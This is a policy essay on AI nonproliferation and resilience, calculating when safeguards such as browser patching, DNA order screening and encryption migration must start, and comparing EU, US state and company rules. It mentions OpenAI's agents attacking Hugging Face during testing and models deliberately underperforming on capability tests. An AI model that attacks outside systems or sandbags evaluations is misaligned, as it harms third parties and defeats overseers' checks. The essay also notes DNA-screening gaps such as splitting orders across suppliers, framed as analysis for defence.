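Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe away from malicious users indefinitely. Toner summarises their proposal as tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards into AI to stop it from helping attackers. They reason that if enough people want to cause mass deaths, and one of them could kill thousands or millions with AI, the first attack could do too much harm for society to wait and learn from it.

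Toner accepts most of that reasoning but rejects the conclusion, because a permanent regime would have to monitor more and more people as the capability got cheaper. The three authors could reply that even a temporary barrier may last long enough for scientists to develop better vaccines, and that a few years of invasive controls might be justified when the risk is a pandemic.

Toner supports "limited, targeted" efforts to delay wide access, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private at first. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two and are at least as worried about AI taking control as about terrorists. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long restrictions should last, which people often don't state.

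Toner's position is weakest where defences take longer to build than a short delay allows. If a vaccine programme needs five years and restrictions delay the capability's spread by only one, she has to accept either four dangerous years or the longer controls she wants to avoid. She acknowledges that the time may be too short, but still thinks effort put into using it will achieve more than effort put into extending it.

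Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, are more sceptical of controls. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if restrictions delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, the urgent task is to make society more resilient. They accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and regard chip controls as a modest way to preserve a national lead. They think preventing wide access for longer would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary access to capable closed ones. They expect demands for such powers to keep growing as AI improves.

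They also object to relying on a single barrier. A discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation everywhere at once, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime. GLM-5.3 is a small example, since one company's decision to publish its weights made both Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions much less useful. Project Glasswing also supports the case for resilience. At the pace of its first 45 days, open-source maintainers would have needed another nine months to patch the serious flaws already reported to them. Doubling that pace would have saved over four months, almost as long as the interval between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

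The best objection to Kapoor and Narayanan is that resilience may not be ready in time either. They concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires. Their main precedent is computer security, where defenders learned from frequent attacks and used freely available bug-finding tools themselves. A pandemic would give defenders much less opportunity to learn. The delay before a capability spreads also depends partly on whether a handful of companies publish their model weights, so it isn't inherently limited to a few months.

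The history of encryption gives some reason to doubt that controls must keep growing. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Governments can therefore misjudge which technology to restrict, and people can get the restrictions removed. But removing the encryption controls took years of protest and litigation, so a temporary restriction on AI would be safer if the law that created it also set the date or conditions for its end.

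## When must work on each safeguard begin?

Whether governments restrict a capability or prepare for it, they have to decide when to start. They can find the latest safe starting date by counting backwards:

latest start = expected date of wide availability − lead time

In this section, a capability becomes widely available when an open-weight model matches it, because no developer can restrict the capability after that. Lead time runs until the safeguard works at the scale needed, so it includes the time it takes to start enforcing a law after it passes, or for users to install a patch after it is written.

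The time to spare, or slack, is

slack = W + R + L − T

- W is the warning, from the first forecast clear enough to act on until a trained model has the capability. It is negative if people learn of the capability only afterwards.
- R is the restricted time, from the end of training until the release or announcement at which people start counting the lag.
- L is the lag, from that release or announcement until an open-weight model matches the capability.
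- T is the lead time.

The first three terms add up to Toner's adaptation buffer. The formula is ordinary scheduling arithmetic applied to her idea, and it isn't an established method in AI policy.

An estimate can easily count the same months in both L and R. The lag from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 starts with the announcement on 7 April 2026, so L includes the months of Project Glasswing, and R covers only the time before the announcement. If an estimate counts the lag from the end of training, R is zero.

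In the invented door-lock example, W is −3 months (March to June 2030), R is 6 (March to September) and L is 9 (September to June 2031), so the manufacturer has 12 months to prepare. If it needs 18 months to redesign and replace the locks, its slack is −6 months. It would have had to start in December 2029, three months before any model could open a lock.

### Browser patches

Browser patches have one of the shortest lead times, at about three weeks (0.7 months). By Anthropic's figures, a serious open-source flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and the next Firefox or Chrome release can be up to a week away. Difficult flaws take longer.

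This covers only flaws that defenders find before attackers have a capable model. After that, attackers can start building an attack whenever a fix is published, and defenders must update before the attack is ready. GLM-5.3 needs 12 to 48 hours to build an attack and updates come weekly, so the slack for a single fix can be as low as −5 to −6.5 days.

Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the public release faster, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Secrecy helps only until the update ships, because AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can find fixes this way in Windows. Browser makers therefore also need users to install updates quickly. Changing the release process is itself a safeguard, and the changes should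 have been in place by late August 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### Screening DNA orders

Nobody knows how much synthetic DNA is currently screened by its suppliers. The usual figure of 80% is old and comes from the industry. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) reports that five companies claimed about 80% of global production capacity when they agreed to check orders and customers. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) gives the same figure for the members of the consortium those five companies founded, and says the true share of screened DNA is unknown. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) described screening as voluntary and said many companies outside the United States did not screen.

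Even an accurate figure for capacity would be a poor guide to safety. If one company had 80% of capacity and twenty small ones had 1% each, screening by the large company alone would cover 80% of capacity, but an attacker could still use any of the twenty small ones.

Nucleic acid screening has taken a long time to become an enforceable requirement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the US government made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024, and an executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace those rules.

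The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy adds independent tests of screening systems and penalties for violations, and takes full effect in October 2027. That is 29 months after the order, with 18 months spent writing the policy and 11 set aside for phasing it in.

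Even then, the policy will cover only people who receive federal money for life-science research. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that an EU rule similarly tied to research funding would have an average annual net benefit of €1.1 billion, compared with €4.6 billion for a rule covering the whole market. But Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) suggests that American rules could also increase screening abroad, because foreign companies may have to screen if they want American customers.

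Buyers can also get round the checks. The policy does not cover DNA-making machines already in laboratories or sequences shorter than 50 units, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that someone could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Joining short pieces is getting easier, and *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) concludes from new assembly techniques that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough.

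IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, about three years from now. The plan also aims to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax. If 80% of suppliers screen, an attacker who picks one at random has a one in five chance of avoiding a check, while an attacker who knows which ones don't screen is almost certain to avoid it.

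### Replacing encryption

The lead time for replacing encryption depends on who is doing it. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography "several years out". After finding weaknesses in older cryptography, they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, at most seven months after their joint statement in December 2026, with critical systems done earlier. But they have plenty of engineers, control most of the systems involved, and may have already done some of the work.

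Others will need longer. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the American government has moved its own deadline from 2035 to 2030, which leaves up to 49 months from December 2026. Qryptonic (2025), citing the standards institute NIST, says that the earlier move from the cipher Triple DES to AES took 23 years. Qryptonic sells help with such migrations, so it benefits if they sound difficult. The older change was also less urgent, so 23 years is better evidence of how slowly organisations move without pressure than of how fast they could move.

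Cloudflare found that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Equipment is harder to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports a warning that, after buying a device, owners may be unable to update the components it uses to check that its own software is genuine. If a factory buys a machine in 2027 whose old cryptography can't be updated, and plans to use it for 15 years, it will have to either rely on that cryptography until 2042 or replace the machine early.

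Confidential data brings the deadline forward further. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as CBS News reports. For secrets that have to last, the calculation needs another term:

latest start = expected date of a practical attack − lead time − time the data must stay secret

Suppose an attack on a hospital's encryption becomes practical in 2035, migrating to new encryption takes four years, and medical records must stay private for ten. The hospital should have started migrating in 2021. If it starts in 2027 and finishes in 2031, it will protect new records, but anyone who copied its encrypted traffic before then can read it in 2035. The deadline for signatures is later, because a forger needs a working attack while people still accept the old signatures.

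### Slack at four different lags

If defenders first hear of a capability when the developer announces the closed model, then W = −R, so the two terms cancel and the slack is L − T. The table gives this slack in months for the lead times above. If it is negative, work had to begin that many months before the announcement.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Lag of 2 | Lag of 4 | Lag of 7 | Lag of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
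| Patch for one browser flaw | 0.7 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +6.3 | +11.3 |
| New encryption at OpenAI and Anthropic | 7 | −5 | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| DNA screening, phasing in a finished policy | 11 | −9 | −7 | −4 | +1 |
| DNA screening, from executive order to full effect | 29 | −27 | −25 | −22 | −17 |
| DNA screening by over 80% of suppliers | 36 | −34 | −32 | −29 | −24 |
| New encryption across the American government | 49 | −47 | −45 | −42 | −37 |

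Every row uses the same lags only so that the rows can be compared. Nobody has measured a lag for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and a cryptographic attack may spread without any open-weight model, because a document leaks or someone else discovers the same attack.

Some of the work that has to begin before the announcement could still wait until the capability exists, if the developer warns defenders early. If the warning comes the day training ends, six months before the announcement, every figure in the table rises by six. OpenAI and Anthropic could then finish their own migration in time at any of the four lags. Phasing in a finished screening policy would still be late at a lag of two or four months. The last three safeguards would be late even at a lag of twelve months, so work on them has to begin before any model has the capability.

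Bernardi and colleagues distinguish reactive adaptation, which responds to harm, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. For those three safeguards, only proactive adaptation can happen in time. Project Glasswing's five-month head start was useful because patching software is quick. A similar head start in biology would help much less.

### Why plan for a short lag?

Estimates of the lag range from two to ten months, and forecasts of when a particular danger will first appear are even less certain. The best date to plan for depends on how the downsides of being early compare with those of being late.

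RAND estimates that each euro spent on mandatory DNA screening avoids €6 of losses. If screening costs one unit a month, each month it runs before it is needed wastes one unit. Each month it is needed but not in place causes six units of avoidable losses and saves one unit in costs, a net loss of five. The next table gives the average loss for each planned date, assuming that lags of 2, 4, 7 and 12 months are equally likely.

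| Safeguard ready after | Average loss if early and late months cost the same | Average loss if a late month costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 months | 3.25 | 5.25 |
| 7 months | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| 12 months | 5.75 | 28.75 |

If being a month early is as bad as being a month late, planners should aim for the middle of the range. If being late is five times as bad, they should aim for the shortest lag. More generally, if each month early causes a loss of E and each month late causes a loss of D, the safeguard should be ready when the chance that the capability has already spread reaches E/(E + D). With RAND's five-to-one ratio, that chance is one in six.

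The ratio is uncertain because RAND's estimated benefits include preventing accidents as well as deliberate attacks, the results depend heavily on assumptions about rare disasters, and part of the funding came from Sentinel Bio, where Monrad and colleagues work to expand screening. The ratio might be close to one for a rushed browser update that breaks hospital software, and is probably higher than five for a pandemic that could kill millions.

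Acting early also risks choosing the wrong safeguard. A bank that has just moved to cryptography based on structured lattices may have to move again if someone turns Anthropic's theoretical attack into a practical one. But as the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio points out in Free Press Journal, stopping the migration would leave companies on RSA and similar methods, which quantum computers could break with far fewer resources. His colleague Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends combining several systems, so that an attacker has to break all of them.

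A government can also do the cheaper, more flexible work first. An organisation that lists everywhere it uses encryption will need the list whichever replacement it chooses. If the American government had already had a finished screening policy in May 2025, it could have skipped the 18 months of writing and needed only the 11 months of phasing in, cutting the remaining lead time by more than half. Writing the rules early would have cost little compared with making every supplier screen early.

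### How often should developers test?

Defenders can use a warning only if testers notice the capability in time. Ability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests t months apart, where d is the doubling time in months. This is the same formula as for time horizons.

| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
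| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

AISI's estimate for cyber tasks has fallen from about eight months towards four, so a developer that used to test every six months would now have to test about every three to keep the growth factor between tests the same.

More frequent tests are not enough if the safeguard also takes time to build. The developer therefore needs a safety margin, which means starting work at an alarm level some way below the dangerous one. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm level in one test and passes it the next day. The developer finds out t months later and then needs another T months to prepare. A suitable alarm level is therefore

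alarm level = dangerous level / (u × 2^((t + T)/d))

where u allows for tests that understate the model's ability. Suppose that models become dangerous when they can complete eight-hour tasks, ability doubles every four months, and the true ability may be 1.5 times the measured one.

| Time between tests | Lead time of the safeguard | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | Tasks of 2 hours 15 minutes |
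| 6 months | 2 months | Tasks of 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 3 months | 12 months | Tasks of 24 minutes |

If a safeguard takes a year to prepare, the alarm level must be set so low that models reach it long before they seem threatening. For safeguards that take longer, the level would be so low that testing adds little and governments have to act on a forecast.

Even a generous margin can be too small if progress speeds up. The length of cyber tasks rose from 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to eight hours for Mythos Preview, a 30-fold increase in about eight months. Doubling every four months would have produced only a fourfold increase.

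Developers should therefore test whenever they finish a new model version or greatly improve the software around a model, as well as on scheduled dates. The tests must also measure partial progress, because on AISI's Zero Energy network, an alarm based on complete attacks would have gone off only after models could finish the attack every time.

Deciding what level of capability is dangerous is a separate problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests starting with the harm that society will accept. For example, a regulator might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. Researchers would then work out which abilities could push the risk past that limit and set a capability threshold accordingly.

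American aviation rules limit risk directly, allowing at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that prevents safe flight. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for such a limit, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Developers can measure and forecast training compute early, but it predicts danger poorly, so they would use it only as a first filter. A developer could therefore begin preparing tests when it plans a large training run, before the model exists.

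### Which date applies to each safeguard?

For each safeguard, the last table gives the latest of the five dates in the lock example by which it must work. Each choice of date is a judgement based on the reasons given, and assumes the capability is dangerous enough to justify the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Latest date by which it must work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating and monitoring models under test | Present in a trained model | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test |
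| Protecting weights from theft | Present in a trained model | A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Present in a trained model | Every month without a test takes a month from defenders |
| New encryption for long-lasting secrets | Present in a trained model, preferably years earlier | Adversaries are already storing encrypted data |
| New digital signatures | Discovered by testing | Someone could steal a description of the attack and forge signatures with it |
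| Secure handling of dangerous findings, and a way to warn those affected | Discovered by testing | Staff have to know at once whom to tell and what to keep private |
| Identity checks, refusals and account monitoring | Available to selected outsiders | The first outside user could misuse the model or lose control of an account |
| Faster software updates | Matched by an open-weight model | Many more attackers can then turn published fixes into exploits |
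| Screening of DNA orders | Matched by an open-weight model | A developer's refusals no longer stop novices; for experts the date has passed wherever design tools are already free |
| Vaccines, protective equipment, backup power and recovery drills | Matched by an open-weight model | Nobody can recall the model, and any further delay from laboratory work is uncertain |
| Police and courts able to handle many small offenders | Cheap to run on ordinary hardware | Until then, many offenders need rented computers, and the companies renting them out can refuse or report some of them |

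## What do laws and company policies require, and at what moment?

Most rules for advanced AI take effect when a developer trains a very large model or releases one. Few take effect when someone discovers a dangerous ability, and hardly any when that ability spreads. The time a rule gives defenders depends on the event that triggers it, the deadline that follows, and whether the rule covers internal use.

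Legislators and companies mostly use two kinds of threshold to trigger their requirements. A compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a set number of calculations, which laws often count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A capability threshold covers every model that can do a particular thing, such as give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen.

### The European Union's AI Act

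The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this test. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that which models are covered may change as the state of the art changes and society adapts to it. The threshold is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

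The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP knows before the run starts that it will pass the threshold, so the deadline can fall months before the model exists. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also itself designate a model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has no deadline for doing so.

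*Article 55* then requires the developer to test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce risks from its development, release and use, and report serious incidents. Because the article covers development, these duties apply before release, but only to companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market can include using it internally, if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The duties may therefore not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI abandoned, could be an example.

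Developers can show compliance by following the Commission's Code of Practice. Those that do not must demonstrate another adequate method, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Code requires a written safety framework, and a report on each model by the time of its release. The framework must estimate when the developer's models will reach the next tier of risk, a forecast that few legal texts require. It must also assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), so staff who discover a dangerous ability should know who has to act on it.

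These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not those for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

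*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. The Hugging Face attack had happened four months earlier, so in this case supervision came well after the harm. The newsletter also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office may be moving towards closer checks, since the European Commission is seeking advice on "embedded evaluations" of these models in its *Call for participants*.

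### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally used the same compute figure together with a training cost above $100 million, but the final version adopts California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois's SB 315 generally follows the other two.

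| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public report on a new model | Before or at deployment | Largely as in California | Before or at deployment |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it; risk summaries to the state every three months | Largely as in California | Framework must cover it |
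| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

None of the three requires a developer to wait between publishing its report and releasing the model, so a company can do both on the same day, which gives defenders no time to prepare before the release.

California's rule on internal use comes closest to an early warning. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) says large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. An analysis for the California Legislature notes these summaries are confidential. State officials could therefore learn of a dangerous ability before release, but a water company or software maintainer would not, unless officials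 found a way to warn them. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that a developer's published framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights.

The incident deadlines differ by more than the table shows, because each starts only if an event counts as an incident. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The 72-hour limit described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* would have run out on 23 July, and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. But California's Act counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would have no duty under that rule to report that a spy had copied a frontier model if nobody was hurt. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified, since it injured nobody.

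Only Illinois requires an outside audit. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, as Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* explains, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. A yearly audit can show whether a company's procedures work, but auditors will rarely be the first to notice a new capability.

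Congress may add a federal law, the proposed FRONTIER Act, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The original bill would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting requirements of their own. On 19 November, its co-author Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. This rule would apply inside the company, possibly long before a release. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

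### Voluntary federal arrangements

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is long enough to patch a typical browser flaw but much too short to replace encryption. Ninety days would also have been too short to replace encryption, but it would have given a power company a more realistic chance to test and install updates.

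Outsiders cannot judge how well this works. In September, a group of advocates was still asking the President to publish the framework behind the order (*Americans for Responsible Innovation's Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework (2026)*).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The monitoring covers both training and deployment and is supposed to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

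The accord therefore starts earlier than most state duties, but it creates no legal obligation, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also has no deadlines, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both comply even if one tested a model before its first internal use and the other only just before release. The signatories concede that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

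### What the companies have promised

Company policies rely mainly on capability thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI acted on this distinction in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra before testing was finished because it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

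Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and the company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also conducts this review before large-scale internal use.

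OpenAI went further in September 2026, taking the position that safety cases should come before any more frontier reinforcement learning runs. None of the laws above requires so much so early. Such a safety case would be difficult to make because OpenAI would have to argue that a model is safe before it exists. It could use tests of earlier versions and forecasts of what the training will add, but forecasts of particular abilities are poor. The argument would therefore have to depend largely on isolation and monitoring that work even if the model is more capable than expected.

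Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now centres on published plans for future safeguards, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

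A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival go first. Anthropic has also shown that it can delay training without a pledge. But outsiders can't know in advance when a company will stop if it decides case by case instead of making a pledge.

State law makes company promises somewhat more binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own framework. The state can't stop the developer from weakening that framework, but the developer must publish and justify any material change. A capability threshold in a company policy is therefore reliable only if the company is willing to keep it when a model gets close.

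### How a compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold at first catches only the leaders, because only they can afford such large training runs. As methods improve, equally capable models eventually need less compute than the threshold. If the first model with some dangerous ability takes m times the threshold to train, and the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, the formula for a follower's lag also gives the time until an equally capable model can stay below the threshold:

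t = ln m / ln g years

| Compute of the first model with the ability | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 times the threshold | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 10 times the threshold | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |

Two models of similar ability may already fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 on CAISI's tests with about a seventh of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro is just 3% below the EU threshold and GPT-5 is well above it, at roughly 7 × 10²⁵. On these figures, the EU presumes systemic risk for GPT-5 but not for V4 Pro, and neither reaches the American threshold of 10²⁶. The estimates are too rough to establish whether V4 Pro is below the EU threshold, but a model of the same ability trained a year later should be well below it.

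The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't solve the problem, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, and by April 2026 GPT-5 was no longer among them. In Toner's terms, the definition is a frontier target, whereas most misuse depends on a fixed level of ability. The Commission could still designate V4 Pro if it judged the model to have an equivalent impact.

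The rules also have a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Teaching a downloaded model to build exploits would probably take far less. If the original developer sells nothing further in Europe and the modifier is not a provider, there may be no one who has to test the modified version.

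The threshold also becomes too broad. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer that keeps pace with this growth on a tenth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold about 17 months after the leader. By then its model may be ordinary. Raising the threshold would spare such developers but let through more dangerous models trained with less compute, while lowering it would do the reverse. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that developers can contest the EU presumption by showing that a model is not a systemic risk. This helps when the threshold catches a model needlessly, but dangerous models below it are still missed.

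Despite these faults, legislators have good reasons to keep a compute threshold as a first filter. It's the only one of these triggers a developer can know about before training, so it allows the earliest deadlines. Regulators can check it against records of chips and electricity, whereas a model might deliberately underperform on a capability test. It also spares the great majority of developers from expensive testing. And it points regulators to the right companies, since new general-purpose abilities usually appear first in the models of those that spend the most.

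A size threshold needs a second check for the models below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models, but someone has to notice them first. California's legislature postponed the issue, finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

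### The rules against the five dates

The next table sorts the main duties by the dates in the lock example.

| Date | Laws | Voluntary measures and company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Present in a trained model | EU notification, often earlier; EU duties on risks from development; state-law frameworks for internal use and unreleased weights | Monitoring during training under the accord; OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models and its safety cases before further training |
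| Discovered by testing | EU notification within two weeks if the model matches the most advanced ones; Californian risk summaries every three months | Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Available to selected outsiders | EU model report; state reports before or at deployment | Government access 30 days before release; safeguards for High models |
| Matched by an open-weight model | Duties only for the new model's developer, if it is above a threshold | Nothing for defenders |
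| Cheap to run on ordinary hardware | Nothing specific | Nothing |

The requirements in the second row are weaker than they look. Nobody has to tell affected outsiders that a test has revealed a dangerous ability. A developer that finds such an ability the day after sending California its summary could wait three months to report it, and the state would keep that report confidential.

No rule in the table prepares anyone for the release of an open-weight equivalent. The rules that do mention one relax a developer's duties. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer from its commitment to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Both exceptions make sense for the developer, which would otherwise pay to guard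 something its customers can get elsewhere. But hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers face greater danger once an open-weight equivalent is released, and none of these rules gives them new duties.

In September 2026, CAISI reported how close GLM-5.3 had come to the American frontier in cyber skills, but no law required anyone to act on that finding. A legislature could make duties begin earlier, when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. For example, it could require a government institute to estimate at that point when an open-weight model will match the ability, and require the responsible ministries to have specified defences working by that date. Such a law would bind governments and the operators of important systems, whereas nearly all existing duties fall on the companies that build the models.
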